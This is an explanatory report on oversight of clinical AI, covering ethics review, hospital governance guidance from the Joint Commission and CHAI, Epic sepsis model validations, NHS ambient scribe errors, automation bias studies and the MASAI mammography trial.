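Trials like these were scarce in the early 2020s. WHO reports 65 randomised trials of medical AI published between 2020 and 2022, and says that few developers publish the results of their own tests. The figure is old and counts trials rather than products, so a hospital can't use it to work out what share of authorised devices had a prospective test (on new patients rather than stored records), a test with users, or public results for different groups of patients. IMDRF's principle 9 alone wouldn't fill that gap, because it calls for developers to give subgroup results to users, not to publish them.

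### What research ethics committees review

A research ethics committee is an independent group that reviews research involving people before it begins. In its 2026 report, WHO considers three kinds of work: analysing health data with AI, using AI as a research assistant, and studying AI tools meant for health care. The developer of the stroke tool would be doing the first kind when training it on stored scans, and a hospital would be doing the third when trying it on patients.

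WHO says researchers should run trials with patients for a tool meant for direct use on people, and a committee should review that research. The committee's job includes judging whether the study is scientifically sound and worth doing. Good results on old records may not justify a trial, and WHO suggests that committees might ask for more evidence, such as a small proof-of-concept study. They could also ask researchers for a risk assessment, an assessment of wider effects on equity and the environment, and details of the data behind the model, including any tests for bias.

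Committees also check how researchers choose and inform participants. A team might recruit patients who resemble those in the training data, which would make the tool look better than it is. For consent, WHO wants researchers to explain the role of AI in plain language. They may also need to disclose likely errors, the companies involved and any plan to train a model on the participants' data. WHO doesn't think participants necessarily need to know how the algorithm reaches its answer, and doctors also test medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands.

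One of WHO's case studies involves a tool for identifying bacteria and fungi from 25,000 microscope images. The researchers planned to validate it in clinics without letting it influence treatment. The committee asked how they would make sure no one relied on it during the study. WHO says the committee could also have asked what health workers would have to do to confirm a diagnosis and avoid automation bias. Asking this before release is useful because the developer can still change the design.

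### Why WHO doubts that ethics review is fit for AI

Much of the work never reaches a committee. According to WHO, US rules on research with human participants exclude studies of de-identified health records, and Swiss and EU rules don't require review for research on anonymised data. A developer could therefore train the stroke tool on thousands of anonymised scans without a committee asking whose scans they were or who was missing. India's medical research council is stricter and requires review when researchers use health datasets.

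Company research can also escape ethics review. A company may describe its tests as quality control or product improvement and not submit them, and a committee may accept that description. Some companies use in-house committees or pay outside ones. WHO also describes a collaboration between the AI company DeepMind and Britain's National Health Service in which identifiable patient records were transferred without explicit consent. No research ethics committee had approved the project.

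Even when a committee reviews a study, it examines the plan before the research starts, but bias and other harms may appear only near the end or after release. International guidelines call for continuing review, but committees often neglect it for lack of resources. A research result can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months. WHO adds that many committees lack technical expertise and training, and that committees in different countries may give conflicting instructions about the same study.

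WHO doesn't want to send everything to these committees because the volume could overwhelm them. It proposes sharing the work with research funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to health data. This is sensible for university research, but it would do less to oversee a company that pays for its own work, uses its own data and publishes nothing, because funders, journals and data committees have little to withhold from it.

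### What a developer can leave out

IMDRF's principles are not binding, even for medical devices. But device manufacturers must follow other rules on quality and risk management, and in many cases a regulator examines their evidence before the device can be sold.

In the United States, if a product is not legally a medical device, device law does not require its developer to involve clinicians and patients in the design, test it on representative patients or watch doctors use it. Nor does it require the developer to provide probabilities, subgroup results, a stop function or a log. A hospital may still refuse to buy the product, or an injured patient may sue. A formal study with patients may also need ethics approval, which gives companies an incentive to release the product first and call the later work "improvement", since this may avoid that review.

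Decision support software is a partial exception, because it stays outside device regulation only if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes makes no recommendations, so it doesn't have to meet even this condition.

WHO describes how quickly AI tools can spread in health care. A large US supplier of electronic health records and a partner company introduced an ambient scribe that drafted more than 150,000 notes in 12 months. WHO asks whether anyone had tested tools like this for safety and usefulness before release, and whether the research had adequate oversight.

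The same supplier had earlier released a sepsis prediction model that it developed and tested on its own patient records. Independent researchers found that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for nearly one in five hospitalised patients. The company disputed the findings but later released a new version, with different variables, a different definition of when sepsis begins and new advice on adjusting the model to each hospital. By then, many US health systems had used the original. WHO suggests that for tools released this quickly, liability law may be the only way to discourage harmful practices.

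## Oversight when a health organisation adopts a system

By the time a hospital considers the stroke tool, the developer has settled most of its design. The hospital can still test the tool on its own patients, restrict where staff use it or refuse to buy it. In the United States, two private bodies, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), have published joint advice on how to do this. The Joint Commission is the country's main hospital accreditor. CHAI is a non-profit founded by clinicians, and its members include health systems, patient groups and companies.

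### From request to first patients

In *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), CHAI sets out a life cycle that runs from defining a problem to wide deployment. Suppose the head of a stroke unit asks for the tool. CHAI recommends a formal process for such requests and wants staff to find the cause of their problem first. An automatic alert might help if treatment starts late because scans sit for an hour before a radiologist reads them. It won't help if patients wait an hour for a porter to take them to the scanner, and in that case the request should go no further. CHAI also suggests keeping an inventory of AI already in use, which helps a hospital find tools that a software update added without anyone requesting them.

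A committee then reviews the request and decides how risky the tool is and on what terms the hospital may use it. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and CHAI, suggests drawing the committee's members from management, compliance, IT, patient safety, cybersecurity and the relevant clinical department, along with people who can represent staff and patients. An existing committee can do the job.

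CHAI's risk tool gives a low risk rating for human review if an expert always checks the output before anyone acts on it, and a high rating if nobody does. The stroke tool would rate high if it pages the team directly and low if a radiologist confirms each alert first. This makes the committee think about review early, but the committee could get the lower rating by writing a review step into the procedure, whether or not the radiologist has time for it. The committee could also stop the adoption of the stroke tool at this point if, for example, nobody is on duty at night to answer the pages.

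The hospital then negotiates a contract with the vendor. CHAI recommends terms that require transparency about training data and give the hospital a right to audit the vendor and a way to end the agreement. The hospital also needs to settle who will monitor the tool and how the vendor will announce updates. If the vendor won't say which patients its test scans came from, the hospital has a good reason not to sign. CHAI acknowledges that small clinics have little bargaining power, so they may have to choose between the vendor's standard terms and no tool.

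For local validation, the hospital runs the tool on its own past scans and compares the flags with the final diagnoses. The committee should write down the result it needs before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, it can easily decide afterwards that a disappointing result is acceptable. The result is also less certain when the sample contains few strokes. If the tool finds 50 of 60, its detection rate in the sample is 83 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 72 to 91 per cent.

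Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, argues that health systems need governance structures that define who owns and answers for the risks of a clinical AI tool throughout its life. For the stroke tool, the owner might be a consultant radiologist who receives complaints and has the authority to turn off the alerts. If nobody will take this role, the hospital shouldn't go ahead with the tool. The EU AI Act will make part of this a legal duty for deployers of high-risk systems.

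CHAI classes staff training on the particular tool as a "must have" and general AI literacy as "nice to have". This seems right, because a radiologist gains more from seeing ten strokes the tool missed than from a lecture on neural networks.

In a silent trial, the tool analyses live scans but nobody sees the results. This can expose faults that tests on old scans miss, such as alerts that would arrive after the radiologist has read the scan. A silent trial can't test how staff respond, so CHAI follows it with a small pilot. The hospital might start with one site on weekdays and extend the tool to nights only if the team answers the pages and treatment starts sooner. The pilot has failed if either doesn't happen, even if the tool is accurate.

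### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask of hospitals

The two organisations announced their partnership in June 2025, with the aim of getting guidance and good practice adopted in more than 80 per cent of US healthcare organisations and programmes, as the Joint Commission (2025) put it. They released the guidance on 17 September, in what CHAI (2025) called the first instalment of their work. It covers much more than medical devices, including software for scheduling, billing codes and insurers' prior approval of treatment. It has seven elements:

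1. AI policies and governance: set up a formal structure, put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep the hospital's board informed.
2. Privacy and transparency: protect patients' data, tell them "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant.
3. Data security: encrypt patient data, control who has access and limit by contract what vendors can do with the data.
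4. Quality monitoring: ask vendors how they validated the tool, then keep testing it in use, more often if it influences clinical decisions.
5. Voluntary, blinded reporting: send confidential reports of AI-related safety events to an independent organisation that can share the lessons without identifying the hospital.
6. Risk and bias assessment: find out whether the training data represent the hospital's patients, and check for bias before and after deployment.
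7. Education and training: teach users how to operate each tool and where its limits are, and tell staff where to find the hospital's policies.

None of the seven calls for a clinician to review each output or be able to override it. The guidance mentions human judgment in passing, but it is about how the organisation manages AI. CHAI's later playbooks come closer, because they cover clinician override and the need for hospitals to define how staff escalate a problem.

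CHAI (2026) released the playbooks on 27 May 2026, after workshops and working groups that included more than 150 health AI leaders. The playbooks' eight parts cover policy, organisational structures, resources, life-cycle management, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers and training. They also include worksheets, sample contract terms and a questionnaire for new requests.

The Joint Commission launched a certification scheme a few days later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the scheme's five areas as governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training. The Joint Commission certifies the organisation, not its AI products. A patient could therefore learn from a certificate that the hospital has a process for checking its stroke tool, but not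 how many strokes the tool misses.

The guidance, playbooks and certification are voluntary. Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the guidance as non-binding. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that hospitals can seek certification without Joint Commission accreditation. Some of the content repeats existing law, such as HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which hospitals have to follow whether or not they adopt the rest.

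This could change if the Joint Commission made the guidance part of accreditation. Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen told the Harvard Gazette in *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that it hadn't done so but might be moving in that direction. Many hospitals rely on the Joint Commission's accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, and would find it hard to ignore an accreditation standard. Hospitals can also qualify through another approved accreditor or a government inspection, so Cohen overstated the requirement when he said that hospitals in almost every state need the Joint Commission's accreditation.

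### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases came from Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested it. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they used the records of 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019.

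The Michigan team measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would give 1. The team found 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gives a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alert threshold the team tested, 12 per cent of the model's alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each true one.

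Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, with Epic using billing codes. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though its analysis wasn't wrong. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, so the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team excluded scores that came after clinicians had intervened, because a warning at that point is of little use.

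The results also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. Northwell Health researchers later pooled external tests of Epic's tools, from 22 studies at 34 sites, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. TechTarget reports that the average AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65.

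Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. To compare the sites, they looked for the score threshold at which the model would detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases at each.

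| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that were sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites, so the new one is clearly better. But Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have received many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. The last column also matters because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. A hospital with a slow laboratory would get no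 reliable warning for these patients.

All four systems were already using the model when the researchers tested it. Mass General Brigham ran a silent trial before deciding whether to use it, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The health system trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. The model then scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for almost six months in 2024, and clinicians never saw the scores.

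Dutta and colleagues tested one model's scores against three standard definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report different results without either making a mistake. With the definition used to train the model, a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases. It also flagged about 42,000 of the 198,494 encounters, of which only about 4,800 were sepsis. The model worked best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, so a hospital could reasonably switch on the alerts only in the emergency department.

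Some models transfer well to new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested another sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, at four community sites and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). But a hospital can't tell from a vendor's fact sheet whether the model it is buying will transfer well.

Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model might reduce deaths. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after the alerts began, but the study compared patients before and after the change, and staff may have started to recognise milder cases. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

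### How many hospitals test what they use

A survey cited by Solaiman (2025) in *From Bench to Bedside* found that 65 per cent of US hospitals used AI in 2023. Solaiman adds that most hospitals and developers have no committee to assess AI's impact. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally, citing a survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025).

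CHAI reported in a July 2026 presentation that 72 per cent of health systems were using or piloting AI and under 30 per cent had a formal governance framework. It gives no source for these figures and doesn't define a formal framework. The figures also can't be compared with the 2023 figure to establish a trend, because they count health systems, and a single system may run dozens of hospitals. Even a hospital with a framework may not have tested any particular model for accuracy or bias.

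The published tests of Epic's second version come from organisations with research staff. Even MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital that treats many poor or uninsured patients, has its own centre for informatics research. Hospitals without research staff rarely publish evaluations, so the published results probably come from organisations that manage these tools better than average.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model well, even if they can pay for the work. The Mass General Brigham study included two critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases during the trial, while the health system's two academic centres had 3,354. That is an average of about 50 cases for each small hospital to judge the model by. To check for racial bias, a hospital would have to divide its cases into groups, some of which might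 contain two or three patients. The Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to look for bias in their own populations "when possible", but many small hospitals won't have enough patients to do so.

### Who can afford to check

Cohen and colleagues argue in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the Joint Commission and CHAI have made a good start but left too much of the burden with individual hospitals. People at large health systems told Cohen that vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and he thinks many of them could not do what the guidance asks if they took it seriously, and would have to decide whether to use AI at all. Patients whose records helped to train a model might never benefit from it because their local hospital couldn't afford the checks.

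The cost estimate is second-hand, and it applies to complex algorithms, so a hospital shouldn't expect to spend that much on a scheduling tool. The Joint Commission and CHAI also let hospitals match the checks to the risk, use existing committees and get help from vendors. That help can save money, but a vendor's monitoring dashboard may reflect the vendor's choices. If a hospital had relied on Epic to evaluate the first sepsis model, it might have accepted a definition of sepsis based on billing codes and never learned how many patients the model missed.

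Shared testing would address both the cost and the shortage of cases. If 20 small hospitals split a $400,000 evaluation, each would pay $20,000, and together they would have enough cases to look for differences between patient groups. They could jointly examine the vendor's evidence and test the model on pooled records. Each hospital would still have to set its own threshold, as the sepsis scores show, and make sure someone answers the alerts.

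The Biden administration favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would work with the government to test algorithms against agreed standards. According to Cohen, the Trump administration agrees there is a problem but has signalled that it doesn't like this solution. CHAI encourages small clinics to share services with their peers, offers free templates and runs a public registry of model cards, which are short summaries of how a model works and how its developer tested it. The cards are useful for comparing products but don't replace an independent test.

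The same problem is more serious in poorer countries. Solaiman notes that very few countries meet the highest standards in WHO's tool for assessing medical device regulators. In many places, neither the regulator nor the hospital can test a system thoroughly. WHO's working group suggested limiting some riskier tools to certified "AI-ready" institutions, but this could exclude the clinics with the fewest specialists, where a good tool might help most. Letting those clinics use untested tools would put their patients at risk.

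A regional testing service seems better than either. Several countries could contribute scans from their own patients and share the results. Clinics would then need only a short local trial to check, for example, whether the tool works with an older scanner and whether there is anywhere to send a patient after an alert.

### Ambient scribes in the English NHS

Staff can also start using a tool before their organisation has adopted it. Wes Streeting, then England's health secretary, reportedly heard that some clinicians were using ambient scribes that their practice or hospital had not yet adopted. NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, has issued guidance on adopting these tools. In 2025, it wrote to NHS organisations telling staff to stop using scribes that lacked the required registration for medical use. It warned that unapproved products put patients at risk and that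 many did not meet basic governance standards.

A national registry of suppliers now helps NHS organisations choose a product. It lists companies that claim to meet the standards, so each practice doesn't have to find them itself. But the suppliers certify themselves, so a listing isn't evidence of an independent test, and it doesn't show how well a scribe handles local accents. Registration as a medical device may also give little assurance, since an AI tool registered in the lowest-risk class produced the summary that put a false diabetes diagnosis in a London patient's record.

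In July 2026, the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, clarified which scribes it covers. Software is a medical device if it is intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to act without a clinician's review, but not if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. Many scribes are not medical devices under this definition, so the practice may be the only party other than the supplier to check the product before doctors use it. It could start by having two or three doctors compare the scribe's drafts with recordings of 30 consultations, including some with an interpreter, provided the patients agree. That would take a few days and cost far less than the evaluations Cohen describes.

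## The clinician's review of AI output

Much of the guidance on AI in clinical care relies on a clinician to check the output before it affects the patient. Suppose an ambient scribe drafts a note that lists a blood thinner the patient stopped taking in March. To check the note, the doctor has to do five things.

| Step | What the doctor should do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the note lists the drug | The note reads well, so she skims it |
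| Interpret | Work out where the statement came from | The draft doesn't show whether the patient said it or the software made it up |
| Compare | Check it against the prescription record | The record is on another screen and the next patient is waiting |
| Accept or override | Delete the drug | She trusts the draft over her own memory |
| Record | Save the corrected note and report the error | She saves the wrong version, or corrects the note and tells nobody |

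A mistake at almost any step can leave the drug in the patient's record. If the clinician completed each of the five steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the steps were independent, she would complete all five for only about 77 per cent of errors. Omissions are even harder to catch. If the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, nothing on the screen prompts her to look for it.

### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

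In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis. They went through his notes together and found summaries written by AI.

Nolan (2025) reviewed the records and reported the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time the false entry appeared. The entry described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and added type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses. It didn't mention tonsillitis. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The software was Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests summaries and codes for documents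 arriving at GP practices.

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, told Nolan that a person reviews every document before anyone files it or acts on it. At this practice the reviewer, a medical summariser, spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but was distracted and saved the original instead.

Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker told Nolan that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view is more convincing because people who handle documents all day get interrupted, and the software evidently let one of them file an uncorrected draft. The developer could have required the reviewer to confirm each new diagnosis separately. Even checking the hospital's name against a list of real hospitals would have stopped this summary.

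It is also hard to know whether the case was a one-off. The error was discovered because it triggered a letter to a man who knew he was healthy and happened to be seeing a nurse the next day. The NHS worker pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never find out. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* described a similar warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. A scribe had dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. According to Healthwatch, patients are often the ones who notice these errors, so the number of reported cases is not a reliable count.

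### How doctors respond to wrong advice

The London reviewer recognised a bad summary, but in experiments doctors often fail to recognise bad advice, or recognise it less often than they would have alone. Researchers first described this automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision support. It can lead a doctor to accept something wrong that the system shows her, or to miss something the system didn't flag.

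Dratsch and colleagues tested the first form with 27 radiologists. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) considers this experiment the clearest of its kind. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

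| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures overstate what would happen in a clinic, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than from any system in use, and no patient depended on the answers. The table also compares bad advice with good, so the gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

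Evidence for the second form comes from an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The study had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that the hasty reading of unflagged scans in the earlier stroke example could happen in practice.

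Large language models can give an argument for a diagnosis, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of what happens when that argument is wrong. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy and had learned about the chatbot's weaknesses. Each worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model and that the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

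Juniors and non-specialists seem more likely to accept incorrect AI output, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that the article describes, correct AI advice made participants ten times as likely to decide correctly (presumably in terms of odds), while incorrect advice made them less accurate than having no advice. A clinic that buys AI because it has no specialist therefore has the staff most likely to benefit from the advice when it is correct, but also most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

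### Evidence that doctors don't simply defer

Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who could use it were not simply copying its answers.

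These doctors had access to good advice and apparently failed to use it. Goh and colleagues suggested that they might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test these explanations. GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which it modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. Still, a hospital that responded to automation bias by telling staff to distrust AI could make them more likely to ignore good advice. Reviewers have to accept correct output as well as reject wrong output, and a policy that counts overrides as proof of good oversight rewards only rejection.

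*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from real consultations with and without help from a chatbot. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught, because when the chatbot is right, a doctor who defers to it will write much the same note as one who thinks independently.

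Some of the problem may have little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same incorrect advice and were told that it came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount whichever source they were told. A junior doctor who follows a consultant's wrong diagnosis makes the same kind of mistake. One difference is that a model can give the same wrong advice in hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

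Sánchez notes that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or weakly designed studies. This may be partly because researchers usually plan trials to detect benefit and seldom to detect harm. The experiments establish that automation bias exists but don't provide a rate that a hospital could apply to its own staff.

### Colonoscopy after AI

Reviewers can catch what a system misses only if they keep the ability to find it themselves. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. They compared only procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it.

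Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

The study is too weak to prove that AI makes doctors lose their skills, although many people took it as proof. It had no comparison group of centres that went without AI, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same months. The researchers also looked back at existing records. HIFA's *Dr Bot* (2025), an extract from a Medscape article posted on a health forum, wrongly calls the study prospective and says the researchers "observed" doctors becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible. Lower motivation may explain the number of adenomas the researchers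 counted, but they did not measure it.

If motivation is the explanation, "loss of skill" is the wrong description. A doctor used to waiting for the software's green box may search less actively when it isn't there, yet still be able to recognise an adenoma. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to look. The distinction matters because a hospital might fix a lapse of attention by reminding doctors when the AI is off, while a real loss of skill would require regular practice without it.

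The fall also has to be weighed against the gains when AI is on. In the English trial described earlier, AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. A department with both that gain and the Polish loss would find fewer adenomas overall only if it did more than about 58 per cent of its colonoscopies without AI. This rough comparison combines results from different countries and patients. It also assumes that the software keeps working and that finding more adenomas prevents cancer, which these studies didn't measure.

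The more important question for oversight is whether doctors who use AI every day become worse at spotting what the AI misses. The Polish study doesn't answer this, because all the procedures it counted took place without AI. Sánchez proposes auditing clinicians' unassisted performance as a safety indicator, but acknowledges that nobody has validated the idea. A department could do this by switching the AI off for randomly chosen sessions and comparing detection over a year or two. This would also avoid the main weakness of the Polish design.

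### MASAI and a planned division of work

In most of these experiments, researchers gave clinicians an AI system and let them decide how to use it. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) instead tested a fixed division of work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* says that one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also gave the radiologists detection support.

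A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, but most no longer had a second reader. Standard practice takes 200 readings for 100 women. The trial's 44 per cent reduction in reading workload would cut this to about 112, which implies that roughly 12 of the 100 examinations still had two readers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines these results with the earlier detection and workload figures that Sánchez reports.

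| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

AI-supported reading found one extra cancer for about every 700 women screened. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. Some were visible at screening but missed, and others grew later. If reassuring AI scores had made radiologists less careful, interval cancers might have increased.

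The trial found no evidence that the new method increased interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept the method if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The method narrowly met this criterion, but the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging but uncertain.

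Finding more cancers is only good if at least some of them would have harmed the woman. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel points out that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel thinks this suggests real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But a small cancer that hasn't spread could be one that treatment cures or one that would never have caused harm. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show whether the panel is right.

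MASAI's very positive results can be reconciled with the experiments in which radiologists did so badly with wrong advice. The software in the trial was probably wrong much less often than the fake suggestions Dratsch and colleagues used, and a radiologist can check a marked region quickly by looking at it. MASAI also measured the net result, so the radiologists may well have followed some bad advice but gained more from good advice. The trial's main results don't show how often either happened.

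This division of work adds a second reader when the software gives a high score, but not when it may have missed a cancer. In a Norwegian study of two versions of the same type of software, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist, with a lower score on the screen. The NHS readers in the eye-tracking study did worst in this situation. The interval cancer results suggest that the rule did no great harm in Sweden, but a programme copying it should keep counting interval cancers.

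A hospital that buys similar software can't assume it will get the same results as the MASAI trial. The trial covered one system in one organised programme, with rules about who read which mammograms. In a country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram, there is no second reading to remove, so the same rules would increase the workload.

### How many errors remain after review

MASAI counted what happened to patients. Most organisations don't, but they can at least estimate how many errors get past their reviewers. If N outputs contain errors at rate e and reviewers catch a share d of them, the number left is:

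N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose an ambient scribe writes 10,000 notes and 200 of them (2 per cent) contain an error. Suppose also that doctors catch 80 per cent of the errors when they spend 60 seconds on each note, and half when they spend 20 seconds. The table includes two other ways of reviewing the notes. In the third row, a second doctor checks every note for another 20 seconds without knowing what the first one found. In the fourth, doctors spend 60 seconds on each of the 2,000 most complicated notes, which are assumed to contain 120 of the 200 errors, and 20 seconds on each of the rest.

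| Review | Errors left | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds per note | 40 | 167 |
| 20 seconds per note | 100 | 56 |
| Two independent 20-second reviews | 50 | 111 |
| 60 seconds on complicated notes, 20 on the rest | 64 | 78 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much four practices can differ while all complying with a policy that "a clinician must review the output". The slowest takes 111 hours more than the fastest and catches 60 more errors, which is nearly two hours of a doctor's time per additional error. That time is worth spending to catch a false diagnosis of diabetes but not a misspelt street name, so a practice should estimate serious errors separately.

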